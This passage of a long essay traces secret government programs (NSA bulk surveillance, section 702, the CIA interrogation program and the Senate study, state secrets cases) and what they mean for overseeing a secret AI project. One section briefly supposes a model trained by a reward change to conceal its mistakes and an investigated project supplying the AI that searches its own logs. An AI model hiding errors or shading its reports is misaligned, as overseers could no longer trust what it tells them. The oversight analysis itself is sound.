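After Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, The Washington Times (2005) reported that the committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, had accused him of "feigning helplessness". Roberts said that senators have significant tools for influencing the executive branch, and Rockefeller did have some. He could have demanded more briefings or held up the administration's nominees, and the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say on the Senate floor. He does not seem to have used any of them. But blocking a bill or a nominee works only if other senators support it, and he could not tell them the reason. Revealing secrets on the Senate floor would have risked expulsion and perhaps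 harm to an operation that he had no means of judging.

Cheney said Rockefeller wrote the letter to protect himself. In The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A 'CYA'*, he also says that congressional leaders, including Rockefeller, raised no objection when he briefed them. Both claims may be true, but neither contradicts the letter, because a senator who wants to protect himself can still be right that he lacks the help to judge what he has heard.

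### The revolt of March 2004

Only officials inside the Justice Department forced a change in the program before it became public. By early 2004 Goldsmith, who now ran the Office of Legal Counsel, had concluded that he could not defend parts of the program. Attorney General John Ashcroft was seriously ill in hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to certify the next renewal.

On the evening of March 10, White House counsel Alberto Gonzales and chief of staff Andrew Card went to Ashcroft's hospital room to get his signature. Ashcroft refused too. The next day Bush renewed the program anyway, with Gonzales signing where the attorney general normally would. Comey, FBI director Robert Mueller and several colleagues prepared to resign. Bush met Comey and Mueller on March 12 and agreed to make changes. The main change, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, was to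 stop collecting internet metadata in bulk.

The dissenting officials succeeded where the Manhattan Project's scientists had failed because the White House wanted the attorney general's signature and, in an election year, would have struggled to explain why the heads of the Justice Department and the FBI had resigned together. Their success was limited. The telephone records program continued, and the surveillance court allowed the internet collection to resume within four months. Voters did not know about the dispute when they voted that November.

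On the afternoon of March 10, the White House had also briefed the leaders of Congress. Gonzales later testified that they agreed the program should continue, but several Democrats who were there denied it. No staff attended and there is no public record, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

### The newspaper and the inspectors general

Risen and Eric Lichtblau of the *New York Times* had the story in the fall of 2004, with help from Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer. The newspaper held it for more than a year at the administration's request. Officials argued that publication would alert terrorists. They also assured the editors that legal checks had satisfied everyone involved, only months after the leaders of the Justice Department had nearly resigned over the program's legality. The editors had no way to test that assurance. The article appeared on December 16, 2005, shortly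 before Risen was due to publish the story in a book.

The New York Times report of December 2005 revealed only the interception of calls and emails. Bush confirmed that part the next day and publicly named it the Terrorist Surveillance Program. Officials could then answer questions about the named program without mentioning the rest. At a House Judiciary Committee hearing in April 2006, Gonzales, by then attorney general, repeatedly replied that the answers were classified. The Republican chairman, James Sensenbrenner, asked how the committee could do its job under those conditions, as the Federation of American Scientists recounts. Gonzales maintained that such matters belonged to the intelligence committees alone, although the Judiciary Committee was responsible for FISA, the law that the program had bypassed.

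Prompted by the news story, Congress in 2008 ordered the inspectors general of five agencies to review the whole program. They interviewed more than 200 people, but Ashcroft, Yoo, Addington and former CIA director George Tenet refused to talk to them, according to Democracy Now!'s *Gov't Report* (2009). Their unclassified summary, published in July 2009, described "unprecedented" collection that went beyond what Bush had admitted. *IGs' Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009), from Nancy Pelosi's office, cites the *Times* account of the main findings: the program had received too little legal review at the start, and its effectiveness was unclear.

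The inspectors general sent the full classified report to the responsible committees of Congress. The public got a partly declassified version in 2015, and only because the *Times* had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General. Although the inspectors general had a mandate from Congress, most of their account became public only 14 years after the program began.

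### Secret rulings on telephone records

After the 2004 revolt, the administration began moving the program under the surveillance court's authority piece by piece. Judges could then refuse to authorize it, but they heard only from the government, and their rulings were secret.

In July 2004 Judge Kollar-Kotelly approved the bulk collection of internet metadata. FISA allowed the government to record such data when it was "relevant" to an investigation. In a long opinion, she accepted that only a tiny share of the records would concern terrorists, but reasoned that all of them were relevant because the NSA had to collect on a large scale to find the few that did. She limited the collection to communications channels relatively likely to carry messages of interest.

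The telephone companies had been handing over their records at the President's request. The *Times* story made them nervous, and by early 2006 reporters at *USA Today* were investigating the records program. The government therefore sought a court order to compel the companies, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. It chose section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI ask the court for business records. Congress was then publicly debating whether to renew that section and how far it should reach. Nobody told the public that government lawyers were about to use it as the legal basis for a program covering most Americans' calls.

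The application arrived in May 2006, two months after Congress renewed the law. It relied heavily on Kollar-Kotelly's secret opinion but did not discuss whether the two programs differed in important ways. Her order had covered selected channels, whereas the new request covered nearly all the call records of certain companies. The government's legal memorandum also left out three difficulties. Section 215 provided for records to go to the FBI, but these would go to the NSA. The section did not clearly allow the court to order companies to hand over, day after day, records that did not yet exist. Another statute barred telephone companies from giving customer records to the government except in listed circumstances, which did not include section 215 orders. The government did not raise this last problem with the court until late 2008.

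Judge Malcolm Howard signed the order on May 24, 2006. The ten-page order consisted mostly of rules for handling the data and came with no opinion explaining why the program was legal. The court renewed it roughly every 90 days. On August 29, 2013, seven years after the first order and twelve weeks after the leak, Judge Claire Eagan wrote the court's first opinion explaining its approval of the program.

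The rules let an analyst search the records only by starting from a number that one of 22 designated officials reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. The analyst could then look at that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each telephone had contact with 100 others, a single search could cover up to a million numbers.

The court also depended on the NSA to report its own violations. In early 2009 it learned that, since the first order, the agency had checked new records daily against a list of phone numbers, about 90% of which had not met the required standard. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no bad faith in this or other violations and blamed the program's complexity and vast scope. That finding is much more reassuring about the agency's motives than about oversight, because for almost three years the judges had been renewing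 a program that did not work as they believed.

### The question in the Senate

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, a Democrat on the intelligence committee, knew about the bulk collection. In 2011 he said on the Senate floor that the public would be angry to learn how the government had interpreted the Patriot Act, but he could not disclose the interpretation.

At an open hearing on March 12, 2013, Wyden asked Director of National Intelligence James Clapper whether the NSA collected any type of data at all on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, then added, "Not wittingly." Wyden's staff had sent Clapper the question a day in advance and afterward offered him a chance to correct his answer, which he declined. In June, after the leak, Clapper first called his reply the "least untruthful" one he could give. He later apologized to the committee for a "clearly erroneous" answer and said he had been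 thinking of a different program.

Even if Clapper made an honest mistake, Wyden and others in the room knew that his answer to Congress was false. For three months, secrecy rules barred the members who had heard it from telling the public.

On June 5, 2013, the *Guardian* published a secret court order, leaked by NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that required a Verizon company to hand over all its call records. Officials confirmed the program within days, and one week after the article, 13 senators asked the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to investigate. Congress had reconstituted the board in 2007 to oversee this kind of activity, but it had no members from January 2008 to August 2012. A later section covers the board's current state.

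### "Congress and a court were informed"

In a 2013 legal paper reproduced by Derechos, the government argued that several judges had found the program lawful, that court-imposed rules limited every search, and that the NSA reported to both the court and Congress. This was a much better defense than the Bush administration had for Stellar Wind in 2001. Judges had approved the collection more than 30 times, and the executive branch had prepared classified papers for legislators to read before votes on renewing section 215 in 2010 and 2011.

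Approval by so many judges is weaker evidence of legality than it appears. Each was renewing what earlier colleagues had accepted, and none heard an opposing argument. Former judges of the court told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that they were comfortable hearing only the government's side on an individual wiretap, but would have made better decisions on new programs if someone had argued against the government. In a 2011 ruling on a different NSA program, Judge John Bates complained that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major program for the third time in less than three years.

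The claim about Congress is even weaker. In 2011 the House intelligence committee offered briefings but did not share the classified paper with the rest of the House, and many members voted without seeing it. Those who read it could not explain their votes to constituents or ask an outside lawyer whether the government's interpretation was sound.

A majority of the board concluded in January 2014 that section 215 did not authorize the program. The records had no connection to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them, and calling every record in the country "relevant" would leave the word with no limit. Two of the five members disagreed about the program's legality, according to a *Times* article quoted in PogoWasRight's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board report says NSA bulk metadata collection*. The majority also rejected the argument that Congress had approved the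 program by renewing the law. It held that renewal could not override the plain text, and that treating renewal as approval would undermine voters' ability to know the law and judge their representatives by it.

Officials said in 2013 that NSA surveillance had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots or similar events, a figure that combined this program with others. After classified briefings, the board could not identify "a single instance" in which the telephone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation into a threat to the United States. In seven years, the records had arguably helped identify one previously unknown suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab but was not planning an attack.

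Courts outside the secret system ruled on whether bulk collection was legal only after the leak. In May 2015 the federal appeals court in New York ruled that section 215 did not allow it, and that Congress could not have ratified a program that many of its members did not know about. The civil liberties groups that sued had standing because the leaked order covered their telephone company. Earlier suits over NSA surveillance had failed because secrecy kept the plaintiffs from proving their case. A month after the ruling, Congress ended bulk collection under section 215 and let the surveillance court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases.

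Officials publicly cited Moalin's case to defend the program, which is how he learned that the NSA had used his records. In September 2020 the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that the collection had been illegal and possibly unconstitutional. It upheld his conviction because the records had not tainted the evidence at his trial. It also said that officials' public claims about the importance of those records to his case were inconsistent with the classified record. By then the NSA had shut down the smaller program that had replaced bulk collection.

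### Section 702

Congress eventually authorized the interception of calls and emails, first in a temporary 2007 statute and then in section 702 of FISA, passed in 2008. Both let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad with the help of American companies. Each year the surveillance court approves the categories of intelligence and the rules for handling it, but not the individual targets. When a target writes to an American, the NSA gets that message too, and the FBI and other agencies can search the collection for an American's name or email address without a warrant.

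Section 702 is far more open than Stellar Wind was. Congress debated it in public, it expires unless Congress renews it, and the government publishes annual figures. In 2025 it had nearly 350,000 foreign targets, up from almost 292,000 the year before, and agencies reported 7,724 searches using terms likely to identify an American, according to Newsmax's *Trump Urges Extending Foreign Surveillance Program Despite Privacy Concerns* (2026). The article also includes a warning that the search count is incomplete because the FBI and others access the data in ways they do not report. Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* describes an April 2022 court opinion, kept from the public for a year, that recorded more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, some of them on people arrested at protests and on 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

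Congress let the section lapse at midnight on June 12, 2026. It had passed several short extensions, but the House rejected another by 198 to 218 on June 11. Democrats objected to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting director of national intelligence, and some Republicans wanted a warrant requirement for searches for information about Americans.

Collection continued despite the lapse. The law lets the court's annual approval run its full term, so agencies may continue until March 17, 2027 (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). Companies that refuse to comply risk fines of $250,000 a day (WBAA, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, 2026). Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton told Congress in November that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in collection (Banner and Backbone,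 *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*). An expiry date gives Congress leverage only once the court's approval has also run out.

By late November, supporters of Section 702 were trying to renew it before a new Congress with Democratic majorities took office in January. Republican Senator Mike Rounds proposed attaching it to the annual defense bill, which almost always passes. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wanted a vote before January because the next Congress would pass "a very different 702". Opponents said using the defense bill would deny members a separate vote on warrants.

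Members may also have to vote without a public account of how the surveillance court now interprets the law. *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA* (Macon, 2026) reports that the court issued a ruling on March 17, 2026, which was still secret in mid-November, two months after the legal deadline for declassifying it. Wyden and fellow Democratic senator Adam Schiff have said it concerns how analysts can read Americans' messages without a warrant. Macon seems to confuse parts of this ruling with an older one, so the March ruling's contents remain uncertain.

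## The CIA interrogation program and the Senate investigation

Senator Rockefeller had only officials' briefings to go on when he complained that he could not evaluate the NSA's surveillance. His committee eventually learned much more about another secret program of the same years, the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. Committee staff read more than six million pages of CIA records and found that much of what the agency had told its overseers was wrong. The inquiry began after the program had ended, took over five years, and led the CIA to search the investigators' computers.

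### Four years of partial briefings

On September 17, 2001, President Bush authorized the CIA to capture and detain people who posed a continuing threat of terrorist violence. The order did not mention interrogation. The agency then held at least 119 people in secret prisons abroad. It subjected at least 39 of them to what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques," which included waterboarding, which brings a prisoner close to drowning, and sleep deprivation for up to 180 hours.

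The CIA first described the techniques to the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee in September 2002, after interrogators had already used them on the agency's first detainee, Abu Zubaydah. The chairman, Bob Graham, asked for more information. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), CIA officials did not answer him and noted among themselves that he would leave the committee in January.

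The committee's other members heard about the techniques from CIA director Michael Hayden on September 6, 2006, a few hours before Bush announced the program to the public. By then, 117 of the 119 known detainees had entered CIA custody. Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat who later chaired the committee, remembered Hayden mentioning a "tummy slap" and presenting the methods as minimally harmful.

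The secrecy also kept senior executive branch officials uninformed. CIA records show no instance of an officer briefing President Bush on the specific techniques before April 2006. At the White House's direction, the secretaries of state and defense were not told the details until September 2003, and one CIA email reported a fear that Secretary of State Colin Powell would "blow his stack" if he were briefed. The CIA's inspector general learned of the program only after a detainee had died.

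Meanwhile, CIA officials, including the press office, were giving journalists classified details of the program, many of them inaccurate, to win public support. One senior officer warned a colleague in 2005 that Congress would cut the agency's authorities and budget if it did not sell its story. These disclosures make it hard to argue that the full committee could not be trusted with information about the program.

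After more members learned of the program, Congress voted in February 2008 to limit the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's field manual, but President Bush vetoed the bill.

### The tapes and the cables

In 2005 CIA personnel destroyed videotapes of the interrogations of Zubaydah and another detainee, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. Shortly before, CIA lawyers had raised concerns that Congress might find out about the tapes, according to Feinstein's floor speech, *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation* (2014). The committee learned of the destruction from the *New York Times* in December 2007. Hayden testified that the destruction had been acceptable partly because Congress had never asked for the tapes, although the committee had not known they existed. He conceded that the agency could have done "an awful lot better" at informing the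 committees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA chief says Congress not fully informed*.

Hayden assured senators that the written cables from the interrogation sites were a more than adequate substitute, and offered to let them read the cables. Rockefeller, then chairman, and his Republican counterpart, Kit Bond, each sent two aides. By early 2009 the aides had compiled an account of brutal, round-the-clock interrogations that were nothing like what Hayden had described in his testimony. In March the committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate the whole program.

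### Reading the CIA's files in the CIA's building

The committee wanted the unredacted records, including real names and the locations of the prisons, and told the CIA it would issue a subpoena for them. The CIA's new director, Leon Panetta, agreed to hand them over, but the agency insisted that Senate staff read them in a building it leased. The CIA built a computer network there and gave the Democratic and Republican staff separate drives.

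On June 2, 2009, the committee's leaders set out their terms in a letter to Panetta. The only CIA employees with access to the Senate drives would be computer technicians, who could not copy or share what they saw unless the committee agreed. Anything the committee's staff wrote would belong to the committee. Panetta replied that CIA staff would also need access to load and review documents. The two sides never signed a final agreement, and each time the committee's staff logged in, they saw a standard CIA notice that they had no expectation of privacy.

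Daniel Jones, a former FBI analyst, led the small team that read the cables, emails, chat messages, contracts and internal memos. The team interviewed no one. In August 2009 the Justice Department had widened a criminal investigation of the tapes to cover the treatment of detainees, so witnesses risked prosecution and the CIA would not tell its employees to appear. Bond withdrew the Republican staff for the same reason. Jones's team instead used interviews already recorded by the CIA's inspector general and its oral history program. Britain's parliamentary inquiry into detainee treatment could not count on having such records when its government restricted witnesses.

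Because the CIA controlled the building, it could remove documents from the Senate side of the network without asking the committee, and in May 2010 it removed 926. It said it had released them before checking whether they fell under executive privilege, the President's claimed right to keep some advice confidential. The White House reviewed them, and the CIA returned most but not all. After Feinstein protested, the White House agreed that the CIA should not do this again.

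### The study and its critics

The committee approved the study on December 13, 2012, by 9 votes to 6. The study was more than 6,700 pages long and had about 38,000 footnotes. Its central finding was that the CIA had repeatedly given inaccurate accounts of the program to Congress, the White House and the Justice Department.

In July 2003 the CIA's general counsel told White House officials that interrogators had waterboarded Khalid Sheikh Mohammed 119 times and Zubaydah 42 times. The Center for Public Integrity's *Senate report says CIA repeatedly misled policymakers about interrogation program* (2014) gives the true figures as 183 and 83. Such errors had legal consequences. The Justice Department had approved the techniques based on the CIA's description of how interrogators would use them, which it did not check, so its lawyers had approved a milder program than the one the CIA was running.

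The CIA defended the program mainly by claiming that it produced intelligence unavailable from any other source. The Senate staff traced where the information had come from in 20 of the agency's most prominent examples and concluded that none supported this claim. In some cases the detainee had given the information before the coercion began or another source had already supplied it, and in others the plot had never been a real threat.

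The CIA sent its response in June 2013. It admitted management failures but said it had corrected them by early 2003, and it denied impeding congressional oversight. Six Republican members signed a dissent. The Daily Herald reports complaints from Republicans and CIA officials that the study used evidence selectively, left out context and lacked interviews.

The lack of interviews is a weakness on some questions. Cables cannot establish whether an official who misinformed a senator was lying or had himself been misled, and they are an imperfect guide to why a prisoner decided to talk. But the discrepancy between 119 and 183 is clear without interviews, so the finding that the CIA misinformed its overseers is better supported than the broader verdict that coercion never worked. Stephen Preston, formerly the CIA's general counsel, also told a senator that the CIA "fell well short" of keeping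 Congress informed, according to Techdirt's *The Senate Is Sitting On A Devastating Report*.

### The CIA searches the Senate's drive

Panetta had CIA staff summarize the documents the committee was receiving. Senators later said these summaries, known as the Panetta Review, contradicted the CIA's public position. The agency considered them privileged and never meant to release them, but copies ended up on the Democratic staff's drive.

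How Senate staff obtained the documents is disputed. A CIA security team concluded that a Senate aide had gone directly to a restricted folder and copied them. According to a passage quoted by emptywheel, the inspector general found that the search tool the CIA had provided did not enforce access limits until April 2013, and saw no evidence that the staff had deliberately exploited the flaw before the CIA confronted them. Jones preserved a copy outside the CIA's control because he feared that the agency would destroy the documents. In a *Guardian* interview reposted by templeton01436 (2016), he admitted that he had knowingly broken an agreement with the CIA by doing so.

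In November 2013 the committee formally asked for the review, and on January 8, 2014, the CIA refused. Over the next few days, two CIA lawyers had three technicians search the Senate drive for the review. CIA director John Brennan ordered a halt on January 14 and told Feinstein about the search the next day. The CIA's Office of Security continued anyway, running a keyword search through all the Democratic staff's emails on the network and reading some of them. In February the CIA reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for a possible crime.

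Feinstein described the search on the Senate floor in March. Brennan publicly denied that the CIA had hacked Senate computers, saying "nothing could be further from the truth" (quoted in VICE News, *The CIA Just Admitted That It Spied on the US Senate*). In July the agency's inspector general contradicted him. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014) states that five employees had improperly accessed the Senate drive or caused others to access it, that the technicians had not been candid about it, and that the criminal complaint against the Senate staff rested on inaccurate information. Brennan apologized to the committee's leaders. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody on either side.

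Brennan then convened an accountability board, which rejected most of the inspector general's conclusions and recommended no discipline. The CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2015) stresses that no signed agreement governed suspected security breaches, and that CIA staff had often looked for documents on the Senate side of the network, sometimes at the Senate's request. Both points are fair, but the board also quoted the 2009 letter that limited access to technicians and accepted that reading the emails was inappropriate. The CIA released redacted versions of both reports in January 2015.

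### Who could publish the result

On April 3, 2014, the committee voted 12 to 3 to seek declassification of the study's findings and its roughly 500-page summary. Three more members supported publication than had approved the study. PBS reported that Feinstein asked President Obama to put the White House, rather than the CIA, in charge of the declassification review. The director of national intelligence ultimately led it, working with the CIA and other agencies.

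The version returned on August 1 left 85 percent of the text readable. Feinstein said that the deletions made the study hard to follow and removed the evidence for its conclusions. A percentage is a poor measure of how much a redacted document reveals, because blacking out a few names and dates can make it impossible to show that the same officials misled two committees. Four months of argument followed over more than 400 requests to restore material. When The Intercept (2014) asked about the delay, the CIA blamed the committee's objections. The objections did delay the report, in that the committee could have had it sooner by accepting the cuts.

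Since 1976, Senate rules have allowed the chamber to vote to publish classified information over a president's objection. The Senate Intelligence Committee chose to negotiate instead, and on December 9 it released a summary with 7 percent of the text still blacked out. The committee's chairman wrote in the foreword that she had not sought declassification of the full study because that would have significantly delayed the summary.

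Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2015. The committee's new chairman, Richard Burr, who had signed the dissent, asked the executive branch to return every copy of the full study. Feinstein asked Obama to keep them. In December 2016, Obama placed a copy among his presidential papers, where it could stay closed to the public for 12 years.

The American Civil Liberties Union sued for the full study under FOIA, which lets anyone request agency records but does not cover Congress. In May 2016, a unanimous appeals court held in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency* that the study still belonged to the committee, even though several agencies had copies. Judge Harry Edwards's opinion relied on the 2009 letter in which the committee had claimed ownership of everything its staff wrote. The committee had insisted on that clause to protect its work from the CIA,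 but the clause also kept the study from the public. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In 2022, it also allowed the government to refuse to confirm where the CIA had held Zubaydah.

### What investigators of an AI project would have to read

The CIA could obstruct the inquiry because it held the documents, controlled the site where investigators worked and strongly influenced what the public could read. A secret AI project would have the same advantages. Its records could not safely leave a secure site, and its officials would be the obvious people to ask whether publishing a finding might help a rival.

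The investigators succeeded because CIA officers had described what they were doing in plain English at the time. Investigators of an AI project would need more than its emails and contracts, even though these would be just as readable. To learn what a model was built to do, they would need its training records: the data, the instructions given to human raters, the behavior rewarded, and the changes made along the way. To check an assurance that the model was safe, they would need the raw results of every evaluation, including unreported tests. Usage logs would show who had given the model which tasks and what it had done, much as the cables showed what had happened in the cells.

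Much of this evidence could be lost unintentionally, since engineers routinely delete old logs and intermediate versions of a model to save space. Panetta ordered the CIA to preserve its records in May 2009, but the agency had already destroyed the interrogation tapes. An AI project would need such an order before training began.

A few determined generalists could learn to read CIA cables, but they could not tell from a training record whether a change in the reward had taught a model to conceal its mistakes. Sometimes the only way to find out would be to run the model again. Investigators would therefore need machine learning specialists with clearances and computing power inside the secure site. Many people with the right skills would work for the project or its contractors, or hope to. The CIA program had a similar conflict of interest. The two psychologists who devised the interrogation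 techniques also helped to judge how well they worked, and the CIA paid them and their company more than $80 million.

Investigators could manage the enormous volume of logs by using another AI model to search them. But if the project supplied that model, they would be relying on the organization under investigation to tell them what was in its own files. They would need a tool they had chosen and tested themselves, running on computers the project could not search.

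## How secrecy ends lawsuits

Unlike the Senate investigators who read the CIA's files, the men the CIA had imprisoned had no committee of Congress behind them and could only sue. In American courts, classification can defeat a lawsuit like theirs in two ways. The plaintiff may be unable to prove that a secret program affected him, so he lacks standing and the judge never considers whether the program was legal. Or he may know exactly what happened to him but be unable to use the evidence, because the government has invoked the state secrets privilege, its right to keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would endanger national security. The two problems often combine, since the privileged evidence may be the only proof of standing.

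### The bomber crash behind the privilege

On October 6, 1948, an engine caught fire on a B-29 bomber that was testing secret electronic equipment, and the plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia. Six crew members and three civilian observers died. The observers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members.

The Air Force refused, at first citing its own regulations. When the trial judge rejected that argument, the secretary of the Air Force filed a formal claim that the plane had been on a "highly secret mission". The Air Force offered to let the widows' lawyers question the survivors about anything that was not classified. The judge ordered the government to show him the documents privately, so that he could decide whether they contained secrets. The government refused, so he treated the Air Force's negligence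 as proven and awarded the widows $225,000.

The Supreme Court overturned the award by 6 votes to 3 in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), which is still the leading case on the state secrets privilege. Under its test, the head of the department that controls the information must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. The judge then decides whether there is "a reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose military matters that national security requires keeping secret. If the circumstances persuade the judge that there is, the judge should not insist on reading the document, even alone in chambers. A plaintiff's strong need for the evidence is a reason to examine the government's claim more closely, but no need can overcome the privilege once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake.

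Chief Justice Fred Vinson wrote that judges could not abdicate control of the evidence "to the caprice of executive officers". Yet his test lets a judge uphold a claim of privilege without seeing what it covers, and the Court upheld this claim without seeing the report. It inferred from the plane's mission that the report might well mention the equipment. It also found nothing to suggest that the equipment had caused the crash, so it said the widows should have tried to prove their case by questioning the survivors. They apparently questioned them after the ruling, and then settled for $170,000.

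### What the accident report contained

In 2000 an heir of one of the dead observers read the report, which the Air Force had declassified. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the report mentions secret electronic gear without giving details and otherwise recounts the negligence that caused the crash. The Air Force had not made changes to the plane that its own technical orders required to reduce the risk of engine fires. The families concluded that officials had lied to the courts to hide this failure, and sued to reopen the case.

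In its 2006 brief in *Herring v. United States*, the Department of Justice argued that the report named the squadron running the project and revealed that the work required a plane that could drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or higher. Officials had worried that such details might lead an enemy to Project Banshee, an effort to build a pilotless guided missile. The trial judge thought an enemy could also have benefited from the report's account of the B-29's mechanical faults and their remedies, which the families regarded as proof of negligence.

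Soviet engineers had copied the B-29 from planes that landed in their territory during the war, so its basic design was no secret. But because they had copied it, they might have valued a list of its faults.

The families lost in both lower courts, and the Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal. But the appeals court decided only that the officials' sworn statements could be read as truthful, because the claim of privilege might have covered the workings of the bomber itself. It did not decide whether the report revealed anything important about the mission. The officials may have sincerely wanted to protect the project and also been glad to avoid embarrassment. Whatever their motives, a judge who had read the report could have told the widows why the plane caught fire without naming the squadron or its mission. The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher similarly argues that the Court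 could have upheld the award or ordered a private reading of the report, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *In the Name of National Security*.

### From excluded evidence to dismissed cases

In *Reynolds* the Court excluded some documents and let the lawsuit continue. *Totten v. United States*, a nineteenth-century case over a Civil War spy's pay, set a harsher rule that requires dismissal when the very subject of the lawsuit is a state secret. In *Yassir Fazaga v. FBI*, Judge Marsha Berzon (2024) traces this rule to the plaintiff's choice to take part in secret dealings. In 2011 the Supreme Court applied it to a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft and refused to decide whether the contractors had defaulted. An engineer or company with a secret contract to work on an AI project could face the same refusal.

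Lower courts have also dismissed cases under the *Reynolds* privilege when the plaintiffs never agreed to a secret arrangement. Berzon lists three grounds for dismissal: the plaintiff cannot prove the basic elements of the claim without privileged evidence, the privilege deprives the defendant of a valid defense, or secret and public facts are so entangled that continuing the case would create an unacceptable risk of disclosure.

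In 2004 the Treasury Department accidentally gave a top secret document to lawyers for the Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, a charity. The charity said the document showed that the NSA had intercepted its calls without a warrant, and it sued. In *Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Bush* (2007), the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that the secrecy of the surveillance program did not bar the lawsuit, because officials had already said too much about the program. But it also held that the document was privileged, that the lawyers could not use even their memories of it, and that the charity could not establish standing without it.

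The appeals court left open whether FISA overrode the state secrets privilege. The trial judge decided that it did, and in 2010 he ruled for the charity based on public evidence. Two years later the appeals court reversed him because Congress had not waived the government's immunity from the charity's damages claim.

The same appeals court decided *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* in 2010. Five men alleged that the CIA had flown them to secret prisons or to foreign governments that tortured them, and that Jeppesen, a Boeing subsidiary, had planned the flights. The government intervened before the company answered the complaint. The court held, 6 to 5, that it had to dismiss the case even if the men could prove their claims with public evidence, because any defense by Jeppesen would create an unjustifiable risk of revealing state secrets. The majority suggested that Congress or the executive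 could compensate the men instead, but the executive was the branch they accused, and Congress had not yet finished investigating the CIA program.

Another lawsuit over that program ended better for the plaintiffs, after the Senate committee published its summary in 2014. Two former prisoners and the family of a third, who had died in CIA custody, sued the psychologists who designed the interrogation techniques. The plaintiffs relied heavily on the published findings, which gave them the public evidence they needed. The government withheld some evidence but did not ask for dismissal, and the psychologists settled in 2017.

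People who only suspect surveillance find it harder to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and rights groups challenged the NSA's surveillance under section 702. They regularly spoke to people abroad whom the agency was likely to target. The Supreme Court held, 5 to 4, that they lacked standing because they had not shown that harm to them was "certainly impending". It also held that they could not create standing by spending money to avoid surveillance they feared. The majority thought their case rested on a chain of guesses: that the NSA would target their contacts, would use section 702 to do it, would get the surveillance court's approval, would succeed, and would pick up the plaintiffs' own messages.

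The majority answered the worry that nobody could ever challenge section 702 by noting that the government had to notify defendants before using evidence derived from section 702 surveillance against them. But prosecutors had not been giving this notice, and began to do so only in late 2013. Secrecy had kept both the justices and the defendants from finding out that the safeguard the Court relied on was not working.

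In March 2022 the Supreme Court decided two privilege cases on consecutive days. The first, *United States v. Zubaydah*, concerned the CIA's first detainee, Abu Zubaydah, who wanted testimony from the same two psychologists for a criminal investigation in Poland. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the CIA held him there. The Supreme Court nevertheless held that the privilege covered whether the CIA had operated a site in Poland, because confirmation by the psychologists, as former CIA contractors, would amount to confirmation by the agency. It ordered his request dismissed. Information can therefore remain a state secret in court after the public has learned it. A leak about a secret AI model might start a public debate without giving anyone evidence usable in court.

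The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fazaga* (2022) the next day. Three Muslim men in California had sued in 2011, alleging that the FBI paid an informant, Craig Monteilh, to collect information on Muslims solely because of their religion. FISA has a procedure that lets judges privately review whether electronic surveillance was lawful. The justices held unanimously that this procedure does not displace the state secrets privilege, which ruled out the argument that had briefly worked for Al-Haramain. They did not decide whether the FBI's evidence was privileged or whether the trial judge was right to dismiss the case.

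When the case returned to the appeals court, Berzon and her colleagues agreed that at least some of the evidence was privileged. But they held that a judge could not dismiss the claims merely because the government said its defense depended on secrets. The judge would first have to read those secrets privately and find that the defense would succeed. In 2025 the government asked the Supreme Court to overturn this ruling.

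By then Monteilh had recanted. According to the Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, he described his earlier declarations as "50-60% lies" or half-truths and said that the FBI had followed specific evidence. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket, *No. 25-430*, the justices vacated the appeals court's ruling on April 6, 2026, and sent the case back for the trial judge to reconsider in light of the new facts. They did not say whether the ruling was legally correct. The ruling's stricter test was no longer binding, and fifteen years after the men sued, no court had decided whether the FBI targeted them for their religion.

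The government has continued to use the privilege. In March 2025 the Trump administration invoked it to avoid telling Judge James Boasberg, even privately, when flights had carried deported Venezuelans to El Salvador. Flight-tracking websites had already published much of the information. Lidgett (2026) reports in *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* that in August 2026 the government used a national security privilege to end a lawsuit over a patent and copyrighted material for identification software. Disputes over who owns the technology in a secret AI project could end the same way.

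### What judges can do with secrets

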